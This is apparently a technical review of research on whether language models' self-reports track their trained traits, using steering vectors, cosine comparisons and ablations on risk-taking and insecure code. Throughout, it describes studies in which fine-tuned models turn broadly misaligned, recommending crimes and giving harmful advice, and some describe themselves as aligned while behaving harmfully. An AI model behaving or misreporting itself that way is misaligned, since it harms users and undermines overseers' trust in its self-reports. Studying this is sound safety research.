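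The code scores also depend mainly on which risk direction is removed and hardly at all on which code vector is added. This is odd because the code vectors originally had different scores. The row and column labels may have been swapped. The pattern would make more sense if they were swapped back, although the principal-component vector would still score at least 0.82, above its original 0.76.

One ambiguity could make the test stronger. The main text describes removing the component from the steering vector, but an appendix caption describes projecting the direction out of the residual stream. If the researchers did the latter, and ŵ is the code direction scaled to length 1, they replaced the steered activation h + cv with

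h′ = (h + cv) − ((h + cv)·ŵ)ŵ

which also removes whatever the model itself had represented along the code direction. An unchanged risk report would then show that the report doesn't need that direction at the layer in question, even if the model normally uses it. Later layers could write the direction back, however, so a thorough test would remove it at every layer.

Even the stronger version would not distinguish separate links from shared reporting, because a general mechanism for describing traits does not need information about code to answer questions about risk. A drop in the risk reports would have been evidence for a shared direction, but the absence of a drop is compatible with both other accounts.

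### Steering with the wrong domain's vector

The transfer test is more direct because it measures effects, and two vectors can have similar effects despite a low cosine. Nguyen and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, a vector built from one set of reasoning tasks had a cosine of only 0.04 with a vector built from exam questions, but still made the model mention more hints on the exam questions.

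When Bozoukov and colleagues steered Qwen with the risk vectors and asked about code, 18% to 22% of the answers described the code as insecure. When they steered with the code vectors and asked about risk, 10% or 11% of the answers were risk-seeking. The three types of vector gave nearly the same results:

| Type of vector | Risk vector, code questions | Code vector, risk questions |
|---|---|---|
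| Adapter column | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Principal component | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Trained | 0.22 | 0.10 |

These rates are far below those the matching vectors achieve, so a risk vector can't substitute for a code vector. But the rate without steering is needed to assess the paper's description of the transfer as "minimal". If the original Qwen model calls its code insecure 2% of the time, a rate of 22% is a sizable effect. If the unsteered rate is also 22%, there is no effect, and if it is 40%, the risk vector makes the model less likely to call its code insecure.

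The paper also doesn't report how many answers each rate is based on, or which ratings on the 0-to-100 scale count as a match. With 100 answers per rate, a rate of 0.20 would have a margin of error of about 0.08, so the differences among the three types of vector could be due to chance.

A random vector of the same length would be another useful baseline, because steering strongly in any direction can disturb a model's answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B. They built vectors for 20 behaviors, such as being organized or taking financial risks, and gave the model everyday situations with two options. For each vector, they measured how much the share of choices for one option changed between backward and forward steering.

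A behavior's own vector moved the choices by 77.9 percentage points on average. Random vectors of equal length moved them by 9.1 points, with a median of zero, while nearly orthogonal vectors from other behaviors moved them by 42.8 points. A nearly orthogonal vector from another behavior can therefore have a large effect that its length alone doesn't explain.

This makes it risky to dismiss the 18% to 22% as background without measuring the background. These figures aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured choices instead of self-reports and steered in both directions.

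Their examples also show why a transferred answer may not reflect a transferred trait. Steering with either the disorganization or the sensation-seeking vector made the model leave its recipes scattered. With the first, it explained that collecting them would be more structure than cooking needs, and with the second, it described looking for a recipe as a treasure hunt. A similar difference could go unnoticed in a one-word answer of "insecure." A risk-steered model might choose that word because it sounds dangerous, without any change in how the model represents its code.

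### What the transfer score leaves out

The main limitation of the transfer test is that it counts reports of the target trait whether or not the model has that trait. A model steered with the risk vector has not been trained on insecure code. If it still writes secure code, "secure" is the correct answer, but the test scores that answer as a lack of self-awareness.

Interpreting the result requires a measurement of the code that the steered model writes:

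| Code written under the risk vector | Model says "secure" | Model says "insecure" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | The report is accurate and neither trait nor report transferred | The vector changed the report without changing the behavior |
| Insecure | The trait transferred but the report did not follow | Both trait and report transferred |

Bozoukov and colleagues scored only the self-reports, so the low transfer rates fit both the top-left cell, where the model describes itself correctly, and the bottom-left cell, where its self-report fails. In either case, the rates are no reason to prefer separate reporting mechanisms, because shared reporting also predicts little change in the answers about code.

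More fundamentally, comparing these vectors can't settle the question because whatever turns a vector into a self-description is in the model's frozen weights, which are the same for both vectors. Two very different vectors could go through the same circuits, and this wouldn't show up in the angle between them before they enter those circuits.

A more informative experiment would intervene on those later circuits. A researcher could steer a model with the risk vector, find the attention heads and MLP neurons that its self-reports depend on, and disable them. The researcher could then disable the same components in a model steered with the code vector. If its reports about code failed while its coding behavior and its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, that would be good evidence for shared reporting. If the reports also stayed the same, that would support the separate-links account.

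Comparing more than one pair of traits would also help. The Make Me Say experiments offer an easy addition, since the adapters for "ring" and "spring" were both on layer 16 of Gemma 2 27B. Comparing their vectors would remove the differences in model and layer, and would show how similar two vectors are when only the secret word changes. The risk–code cosines would be more convincing if the ring–spring cosine were much higher.

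### The suggestion of separate personas

Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting context-specific "self-aware personas" instead of developing a unified sense of awareness. On this view, the risk-trained model would act as a gambler who knows they like to gamble, and the code-trained model as a careless or malicious programmer.

The experiments don't test this idea directly. A persona normally involves a group of related traits, so if the risk vector represents a persona, it should also change how the model describes its patience, its sense of adventure or its attitude to rules. The evaluation covered only risk and code. A vector that changed nothing except risk would fit better with a single concept than with a persona.

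There is some reason to take the persona idea seriously for insecure code. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the models rated themselves lower on broad scales such as honesty, which looks like a change of character that extends well beyond programming. The models gave these ratings outside any coding task, so "context-specific" is also an awkward description.

Different personas could still share one reporting mechanism, which could describe whichever persona is active, just as it could describe whichever trait is active. A researcher could test for personas by asking each steered model the same broad set of questions about its character and measuring its behavior on matching tasks. If the code vector changed a whole group of traits and the self-reports changed with them, a persona would be a reasonable explanation of what the vector adds.

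## Traits whose directions overlap

The vectors for a preference for gambles and a habit of writing insecure code have cosines near zero, which is unsurprising because the two traits have little in common. A fairer sample would include domains that should produce the same trait, such as those in research on emergent misalignment, where several kinds of narrow, harmful training data make a model harmful in much the same way.

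The effect first appeared in a model that Betley and others fine-tuned on insecure code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect mostly disappeared, so the flaws alone don't explain it.

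### A common direction for harmful advice

Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports also cause emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compared the directions inside models trained on such data. The usual recipe for a misalignment direction is a difference of averages,

v = mean(h over harmful answers) − mean(h over harmless answers)

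where h is the activation at one layer. By Nadaf's account of their results, the cosines between different models' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers.

Projecting one model's layer-24 direction out of every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and projecting it out of layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Projecting out the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models with different training data and adapter settings. All of these models started from one released model, so the result, like the risk–code comparison, is about different updates to a common starting point.

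The components that produce the behavior also overlap. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 368 attention heads, they inserted the head's fine-tuned output into the original model and measured how far the activations moved toward the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three domains, whereas random top-five lists would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

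Restoring the original output of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. The swapped outputs recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference between prewritten harmful and harmless answers.

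These figures come from only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote the answers that defined the direction in all three models, which makes overlap more likely. Still, they provide component-level evidence, which the risk–code comparison lacks. Haseeb and Tahir did not measure self-reports, but the same procedure could find the heads that produce a self-report and test whether they are interchangeable between domains.

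### The format of the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea of a general misalignment direction. They added insecure code and a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the model says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversational data as code, so that a function returned the bad advice or the odd preference. The table shows cosines averaged over layers.

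| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes, both as conversation | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice as conversation and as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice as conversation and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

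In the Qwen comparisons, the cosine was 0.80 when the content changed but the conversational format stayed the same, and 0.46 when the format changed but the medical content stayed the same. Format therefore seems to matter at least as much as content.

Part of the drop could be noise. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, and a model that rarely gives harmful answers provides fewer examples for estimating a direction. But when Li and colleagues projected the insecure-code direction out of the medical Olmo model, its misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, and noise doesn't explain this increase well. Projecting out the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. Projecting out a random direction would still be a useful control.

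*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, to find features of a misaligned persona. It offers a similar explanation for differences in strength. Wrong advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance, misaligned GPT-4o to a similar degree, and more than insecure code did. The paper attributes this to the common process that generated the advice, not to anything special about code.

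Li and colleagues also found that harmful answers were most common on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the more the activations for training and evaluation prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. This similarity includes the form of a prompt as well as its subject.

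Code is not always an outlier, however. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical responses after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Nadaf then used the differences in activations to define a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008, the average overlap between domains was 0.513, and pairs that included code had similar overlap to the others.

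This is relevant to risk and insecure code because both can be forms of recklessness. With the format held constant, a reckless programmer and a reckless financial adviser look fairly similar inside the model. But using the same kind of system prompt in every domain makes overlap likely, and a contrast between writing styles produced even more overlap, at 0.801. The persona subspaces also come from instructions to play a character, whereas the risk and code vectors come from fine-tuning on unlabeled examples.

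### Similar directions with different self-reports

The models trained on harmful advice can be used to test whether similar trait directions lead to similar self-reports. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six domains and asked each model 350 questions designed to elicit stereotypes, dangerous advice and similar responses. A judge model scored ten answers to each question from 1 to 5, and they counted a question as harmful if its worst answer scored above 3.

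For the self-report, the researchers showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They used 150 pairs of descriptions and took the majority vote over ten runs for each pair.

| Training domain | Questions with a harmful answer | Pairs in which the model chose the misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
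| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The security and legal models were as harmful as the models in the top row but always identified with the aligned system. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division less sharply. Its medical, sports and financial versions chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time, and its legal, security and code versions chose the aligned one 86% to 99%.

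Differences in the trait direction don't easily explain this split, because two models can have similar directions and give opposite self-reports. Weckauff and colleagues computed a harm direction for each Qwen model, using the same kind of difference of averages. The medical model's direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, which is within the range of 0.65 to 0.81 found among the three models that called themselves misaligned.

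This counts against the simplest shared-direction account, in which the common trait direction is enough for an accurate report, but it doesn't establish separate links between behavior and self-report. At a cosine of 0.70, the component of one direction orthogonal to the other still has 71% of the direction's length, and that component could determine the self-report. Fine-tuning on legal or security advice could also have made the model less likely to call itself misaligned without changing how it detects its own traits.

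The all-or-nothing result may also exaggerate the difference. When Weckauff and colleagues had the models rate themselves in several formats, from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models that always chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-ratings had moved toward misalignment but stayed below the midpoint. Making a model choose between two descriptions and then taking a majority vote can reduce a moderate shift like this to a 0% rate of choosing the misaligned description.

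Using similar rating formats, Vaugrante and colleagues found an average self-rated harmfulness of 0.36 in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on how far training on harmful code moves a model's self-rating. They interpret this shift differently because Vaugrante and colleagues emphasize the rise from the original model, while Weckauff and colleagues emphasize which side the model chooses.

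Another test showed each model its own answer and an alternative of opposite harmfulness, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial, sports and medical models picked their own answer 88% to 99% of the time when it was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The first three models mostly picked the harmful option and the insecure-code model mostly picked the safe one, regardless of who wrote it, so these results don't show that a model recognizes its own writing.

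Within each model, the harm direction was nearly orthogonal to a direction separating "misaligned" self-ratings from "aligned" ones. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the model encodes behavior and self-assessment independently, but they didn't steer with either direction to test its effects. The harm direction also came from full answers to provocative questions, while the self-assessment direction came from ratings and short choices, so differences between the tasks could account for much of the angle.

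They also trained classifiers on one model's activations to recognize self-ratings of "misaligned", and these worked well on the other models. That fits a shared reporting mechanism, but the classifiers may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give, which could look the same in the activations whatever led to it.

Weckauff and colleagues found more direct evidence that training can change self-reports with little change in behavior. They fine-tuned models on 600 examples of an AI claiming to be conscious, then on harmful advice. Compared with training on the harmful advice alone, this raised the models' self-rated misalignment but hardly changed the share of harmful answers.

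Realignment in GPT-4.1 provides similar evidence. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their trivia models on correct answers, measured harmfulness fell by 39% and self-rated harmfulness by 77%. When they retrained the code models on secure code, measured harmfulness fell by 38%, from 0.39 to 0.24, and self-rated harmfulness by 36%, from 0.36 to 0.23. Behavior thus improved by a similar proportion in both cases, but self-rated harmfulness fell about twice as much in the trivia models. The exact percentages should be given little weight because they are averages over three model sizes, and the smallest code model didn't become less harmful at all.

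### Twenty behaviors in one model

Emergent misalignment involves several routes to one broad trait. Liu and colleagues compared a wider range, with 20 behaviors based on five psychological questionnaires. They built the vector for each behavior in the same way and at the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which avoids several problems with the risk–code comparison.

Most of the directions overlapped little. The median absolute cosine across the 190 pairs was 0.13, and only eight pairs exceeded 0.5. The main exception was risk-taking. Financial, ethical, health, recreational and social risk came from the same questionnaire, and their directions had pairwise cosines between 0.44 and 0.87.

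Traits from the same questionnaire did not always overlap. Organization and productiveness, both aspects of conscientiousness, had a cosine of 0.03. The largest cosine between traits from different questionnaires was 0.54, for sincerity and social acceptance. Liu and colleagues attribute this overlap to a common mechanism of adjusting what one expresses to win another person's regard.

The cosine similarity between two behaviors' vectors was a poor guide to how much steering with one vector affected the other behavior. For each of the 20 vectors, the researchers chose three other behaviors whose own vectors were very similar, moderately similar or nearly orthogonal to it. Steering shifted choices by 63.0 percentage points on behaviors with very similar vectors, but it had less effect on those with moderately similar vectors (28.0 points) than on those with nearly orthogonal ones (42.8 points).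 The correlation between cosine similarity and effect was 0.38.

Liu and colleagues also gave the original questionnaires to unsteered models. The models' scores differed from their behavior by 22.7 points on average. The largest gap was 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset. These gaps may come partly from comparing rating-scale answers with two-option choices, but they are another sign that agreement between behavior and self-report varies by trait.

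### Whether overlap follows content

Similar content explains some of the overlap, as the five kinds of risk show. It doesn't explain why the vector for medical advice is more similar to the vector for odd musical tastes than to the vector for the same advice written as code. A better explanation is that vectors overlap when the model represents the training examples in similar ways, which depends on the examples' subject, their format and the motive behind the behavior.

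This explanation makes the near-zero cosines between risk-taking and insecure code unsurprising, because the two datasets differed in both subject and format. The risk data consisted of multiple-choice questions about gambles, and the code data consisted of programs. A researcher could separate these factors by training a model on multiple-choice questions to choose insecure snippets over secure ones, with neither labeled, and comparing the resulting vector with the risk vector. A much higher cosine would mean that the difference in format had hidden some of the overlap between the traits. The researcher would still need to test the model's self-reports separately, because the medical and legal models described themselves in opposite ways even though their harm directions were similar.

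## Separate directions for taking risks and for reporting them

Comparing a risk direction with a code direction only makes sense if each domain has one main direction. But even within a single domain, a model's choices and its self-reports about those choices could depend on different directions. The cosine similarity between the risk and code vectors would then depend on whether researchers built them from the model's choices or from its self-reports.

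Studies that only prompt models had already found signs of such a split. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions or attitudes toward a task and then gave them the task in the same conversation. The average correlation between answers and behavior was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and only 0.22 for a card game about risk. For implicit bias it was −0.59, so stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Scores on the Big Five personality traits barely predicted honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking.

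A positive correlation here could arise because some stable state of the model shapes both the answer and the behavior, or because the model acts consistently with an answer still in its context. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task to separate conversations, some agreement remained for honesty and implicit bias, but none remained for sycophancy and the card game.

Steering avoids the problem because researchers can add the same vector in two separate conversations. The same group did this for risk-taking in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026).

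### Two games and two questionnaires

The researchers used four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. They did not fine-tune any of them to take risks.

Both behavioral tests are games from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many of them are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model states in advance how many cards it would turn over or how many times it would pump. If k is the number of cards, the score is

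log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16)

so it is 0 when the model is equally likely to choose more or less than half the deck, and it rises as the model becomes bolder.

The self-report tests are two questionnaires. One asks how likely the model would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. The other is a 44-item Big Five personality questionnaire that doesn't mention risk. The researchers combined its scores into a risk profile based on earlier findings that human risk-takers tend to be more open and extraverted, and less conscientious, agreeable and neurotic.

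They built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

| Family | What the researchers contrasted | Example of the risky side |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Orders or intentions to take or avoid risk in the game | "Flip as many cards as possible" |
| Own choices | Game boards on which the model would choose high or low numbers | No text |
| Risk dispositions | Descriptions of bold and cautious people | Someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" |
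| Big Five profiles | Personality descriptions that don't mention risk | Someone outgoing, imaginative and careless |

Most of the vectors are the difference between the average activations on the two sides of the contrast. The researchers scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at every token in a band of middle layers with strength ασ, where σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along the vector's direction and α is the dose. They steered once with +α and once with −α. The swing is the difference between the two scores.

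They also measured the swings that eight random vectors produced in each model, a control the risk–code transfer test lacked. They counted an effect only if it differed from the average random swing by more than 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction.

### Which vectors change which output

The table gives the median swing for each family, in standard deviations of the random swings.

| Family | Behavior | Self-report |
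|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk questionnaire) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of trait description passed the threshold for self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but passed it for behavior in none of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 combinations but hardly changed self-reports. Only the task instructions affected both, changing behavior in 11 of 16 combinations and self-reports in 24 of 32.

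The task instructions had a large effect on the risk questionnaire, and much of it came from statements like "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy". These are already a kind of self-report, so it's not surprising that they change questionnaire answers.

Stronger steering didn't remove the split. At doses from 0.5 to 8, the average effect of the trait vectors on behavior never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations. Some individual effects at higher doses went in the wrong direction. Qwen, for example, became more cautious in the card game.

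The same trait descriptions did influence choices somewhat when used as system prompts. Behavior typically changed less than a fifth as much as self-report, but it moved in the intended direction in every model. The finding of no effect on behavior therefore applies to these vectors, not to the descriptions themselves. A prompt like "Act as if you're someone who seeks thrills" stays in the context while the model plays, so the model can treat it as an instruction about how to play.

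The vectors from the model's own choices are also hard to interpret. To build them, the researchers ranked boards by how many cards the model would be expected to turn over, then contrasted the top of the ranking with the bottom. But even a cautious player turns over more cards on a board with few loss cards, so the resulting vector could represent something like "the odds are good here" instead of "I like risk". A model steered with it might take more cards because the board seems safer, which would give it no reason to describe itself as a risk-taker.

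Where the researchers read the activations could also matter. Vectors from the model's own choices come from the point in the game where it states its decision, while most trait vectors come from neutral text. Task instructions provide a partial check because their vectors also come from the decision point, and most of their effect on behavior had little to do with risk.

### Instructions about risk and instructions about quantity

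In both games, taking more risk means giving a larger number. A vector built from "Flip as many cards as possible" could work simply by making large numbers more likely.

To test this, the researchers built 12 vectors for surface features of the games and questionnaires. One contrasted the instruction "Always turn over many cards" with an instruction to always turn over few, and another contrasted instructions to choose large and small numbers in unrelated questions. None of the instructions behind the game vectors mentioned risk, gain or loss. But the vector for turning over many cards changed the card-game score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the vector built from instructions to take risks.

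Removing all 12 directions from the task-instruction vectors left 32% of their effect on behavior (95% interval: 18% to 47%), or 14% when each vector is weighted by the size of its original effect. With either average, the remaining effect didn't pass the random-vector threshold at any dose. The task-instruction vectors kept more of their effect on self-reports, about 65%, and the own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behavior.

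However, the correction may remove too much. Players take risks in this game by turning over more cards, so removing everything related to quantity probably also removes part of what it means to follow the instruction. A variant in which the model outputs the number of cards to leave face down would help separate risk from quantity, because a vector for risk should lower that number and a vector for large numbers should raise it.

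The removal also shows that a short component of a vector can have a large effect. In one case, it cut a task-instruction vector's length by only 5% but its effect on behavior by 59%. If the remaining length is 0.95, the removed component has length

√(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31

To supply 59% of the effect, that component must be more than four times as powerful per unit of length as the rest. The result of projecting the code direction out of the risk vector was therefore harder to predict than the lengths alone suggest. The projection removed at most 3.7% of the risk vector's length, but even that could have mattered if the two traits had shared a powerful component.

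### Removing a direction from the vector or from the model

The directions that change behavior are nearly orthogonal to those that change self-reports. The average absolute cosine was 0.41 higher between vectors that affect the same output than between vectors that affect different outputs. This comparison excludes the task instructions because they affect both outputs. The pattern was similar in all four models.

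The researchers used two removal tests to see what happens after injection. The first projects a set of directions out of the steering vector before injection. The second projects the same directions out of the model's activations at every layer and token, which also removes anything along those directions that later layers compute from the steering vector.

A toy model shows why removing a direction from a steering vector can have a different effect from removing it from the activations. Suppose steering adds v = (1, 0), a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second, and the answer depends only on the second. Removing the direction (0, 1) from v changes nothing because the two are orthogonal. But removing it from the activations at every layer eliminates the effect of steering because it erases the copied coordinate.

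The table shows how much of each effect remained after removing the directions of other families that affect the same output.

| Effect | Removed from the vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behavior | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behavior | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions on self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-report | 76% | 32% |

The vectors mostly work without the components they share, but their effects depend on some of the same later computation. The shared-reporting account proposes this kind of arrangement for different domains.

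The shared computation might have little to do with self-knowledge. When the researchers removed the 12 surface-feature directions from the activations, steering no longer changed the self-reports (the median remaining effect was −11%). Removing 12 random directions left 99% of the effect. Every questionnaire answer is a number on a rating scale, so the shared computation may only convert a change in the activations into a higher or lower rating. Removing the surface-feature directions also shifted the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer at all. Repeating the test with free-text self-descriptions would show whether the shared computation does more than produce ratings.

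Self-reports also seem to need directions that the model uses when choosing. Removing the own-choice directions from the task-instruction vectors left 102% of the vectors' effect on self-reports, but removing the same directions from the activations left only 29%. The researchers don't interpret this result, and they didn't check whether it has the same explanation as the surface-feature result.

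The link between choices and self-reports is weak enough that the researchers could push them in opposite directions in all four models, succeeding in 69% to 89% of attempts. This holds even if the two outputs share something later on.

### How far a risk vector generalizes

Risk-taking may be too broad a domain to have a single direction, even for behavior alone. Vectors built from the model's choices in one game, balloon or card, kept 7% of their effect in the other (95% interval 3% to 13%). One vector built from balloon choices changed the balloon score by 1.63 but the card score by 0.03. If these changes were centered on even odds, the first would take the chance of a bold choice from 31% to 69%, and the second would take it from 49.6% to 50.4%.

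The balloon scores are less trustworthy than the card scores because the models rarely answered the balloon question with a bare number. Valid answers received about 4% of the probability, compared with 98% for the cards. But transfer from the balloon game to the card game also failed, and the card scores don't have this problem.

Self-reports generalized much better. Big Five vectors had a median effect of 8.8 standard deviations on the risk questionnaire, compared with 8.9 on the Big Five questionnaire. But in Qwen and OLMo, two of the trait vectors had little effect or the wrong effect on the risk questionnaire. Part of the contrast with the 7% may arise because both questionnaires use rating scales, while the two games have different rules.

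An earlier experiment seems to contradict the narrowness of the behavior vectors. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a vector from the choices of Gemma 2 9B and found effects on quite different tasks. They repeatedly asked the model to choose between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round and a random new one replaced the other. Suppose the model prefers gamble z′ to gamble z with probability

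π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Over many rounds, each gamble wins in proportion to π, which measures the model's preference for it. After 3,000 choices, Zhu and colleagues used regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted π.

Steering with this direction changed the model's choices between new options, such as $5 for certain or a 5% chance of $100. It also changed how the model rated the risk of 150 real-world activities, from bungee jumping to cheating on an exam, and how it wrote about them. When steered toward risk, the model called stealing a cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other kinds of theft.

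Several differences could explain the contrast with the 7% result. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate vector at each layer and picked the layer with the largest effect for each numerical test (layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for risk ratings), whereas the October study used the same layers for every test. Zhu and colleagues therefore showed that one method of building vectors works for several tasks, but not that a single vector does. The Gemma experiment also used very strong steering, with vectors of length 1 multiplied by up to 900, and didn't include a comparison with random vectors. However, a vector built from lists of words like "danger" and "safety" had little effect on choices at the same strength, so strong steering alone wasn't enough to change them.

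What the vectors represent may matter more. A sensible player prefers a gamble with a high chance of $100, so π probably reflects how attractive a gamble is as well as how risky it is. A direction for attractiveness could plausibly make a lottery seem more tempting and a theft less serious, while a direction for favorable card boards has no obvious meaning in a balloon game.

The Gemma experiment also didn't ask the model about itself. A model could rate bungee jumping as less dangerous without saying that it would jump. The vector's broad effects are therefore evidence that some risk-related directions generalize, but not that they connect choices to self-reports.

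*Representational Control* compares the results with human risk-taking, which is partly general and partly specific to each domain. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including the card game, the balloon game and the risk questionnaire. A general factor accounted for about 19% of the total variance (61% of the 31% that their statistical model explained), but for very little of the variance in the games.

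In that study, self-reported attitudes correlated with each other at 0.20 on average, behavioral measures correlated with each other at 0.08, and attitudes correlated with behavioral measures at 0.06. A much larger meta-analysis by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found the same ranking, with correlations of 0.41 among attitudes, 0.20 among behavioral measures and about 0.1 or less between the two.

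The language models show a similar pattern, with self-reports that are consistent with one another and behavior that varies by game. The resemblance doesn't establish a common cause, because the human figures describe differences between people and the steering results describe changes within one model. But it does make the gap between self-report and behavior look less like a defect peculiar to language models, since a questionnaire about risk is also a poor guide to how a person will play a particular game.

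### Why fine-tuned models can still report accurately

These results are hard to reconcile with the fine-tuned models that take risks and also call themselves risk-seeking. The fine-tuning vector and the game-board vector both come from choices, but only the fine-tuning vector changes self-reports.

*Representational Control* suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a link that is weak in the original model. That could be true when training changes the model's weights, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a vector with the model's weights frozen, and it also produced accurate self-reports, so in that case the link already existed in the model.

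Averaging over game boards might miss the same link because it picks up whatever distinguishes the two groups of boards, including the number of loss cards and the size of the prizes, rather than searching for a direction that makes the model prefer risk. Fine-tuning on the questions rewarded only a vector that favored the gamble itself. This fits Wang and colleagues' idea of a general concept of risk that the model also uses to describe itself.

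The experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Gemma 3 12B is larger than the four models in the October study, and the Gemma researchers left out the usual chat formatting. They also asked directly about attitudes to risk, and those self-report questions are closer to the training data than questions about horse races or whether the model is talkative. A vector that makes a model call itself "bold" might not change its answers to a personality questionnaire.

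A fairly simple experiment could narrow down the explanation. Researchers could train a vector on the 288 gambling questions in one of the four smaller models, with its weights frozen, and test it on both games and both questionnaires. They could then train a second vector on the card game alone to make the model take more cards. If only the vector from varied gambles changed the self-reports, the likely reason would be the breadth of its training data. If both did, the important difference would be that the vectors were trained rather than computed by averaging activations. If neither did, Gemma's accurate reports might depend on the model or the questions, and the link between choices and self-reports would be less common than the fine-tuning results suggest.

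## When choices and self-reports run through the same weights

A model can correctly call itself "risk-seeking" for many reasons, because the answer is a single word, but reporting five numbers accurately is much harder. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to choose according to random numerical preferences and then asked them to report those numbers. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment in open models and looked for the parts of the network responsible. Each model learns 100 sets of preferences, so the researchers could check whether a model that reports these accurately can report a new set.

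### Learning preferences from choices

Each of the 100 sets belongs to a fictitious character who chooses between options of one kind. Jason Bourne chooses between central vacuum systems, for example, and Prometheus between hotels. The options differ in five attributes, and the character has a hidden number between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues call these numbers attribute weights, but they are called importances here to avoid confusion with the network's weights.

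The character prefers the option x with the higher utility,

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the importance of attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The fraction puts miles and decibels on the same scale from 0 to 1. The table works through one choice for Prometheus, with invented numbers.

| Attribute (range) | Importance | Hotel A | Contribution | Hotel B | Contribution |
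|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to center (0–10 miles) | −40 | 2 | −8 | 5 | −20 |
| Room size (200–700 sq ft) | 100 | 300 | 20 | 500 | 60 |
| Guest rating (1–5 stars) | 20 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Noise (30–80 decibels) | −80 | 40 | −16 | 70 | −64 |
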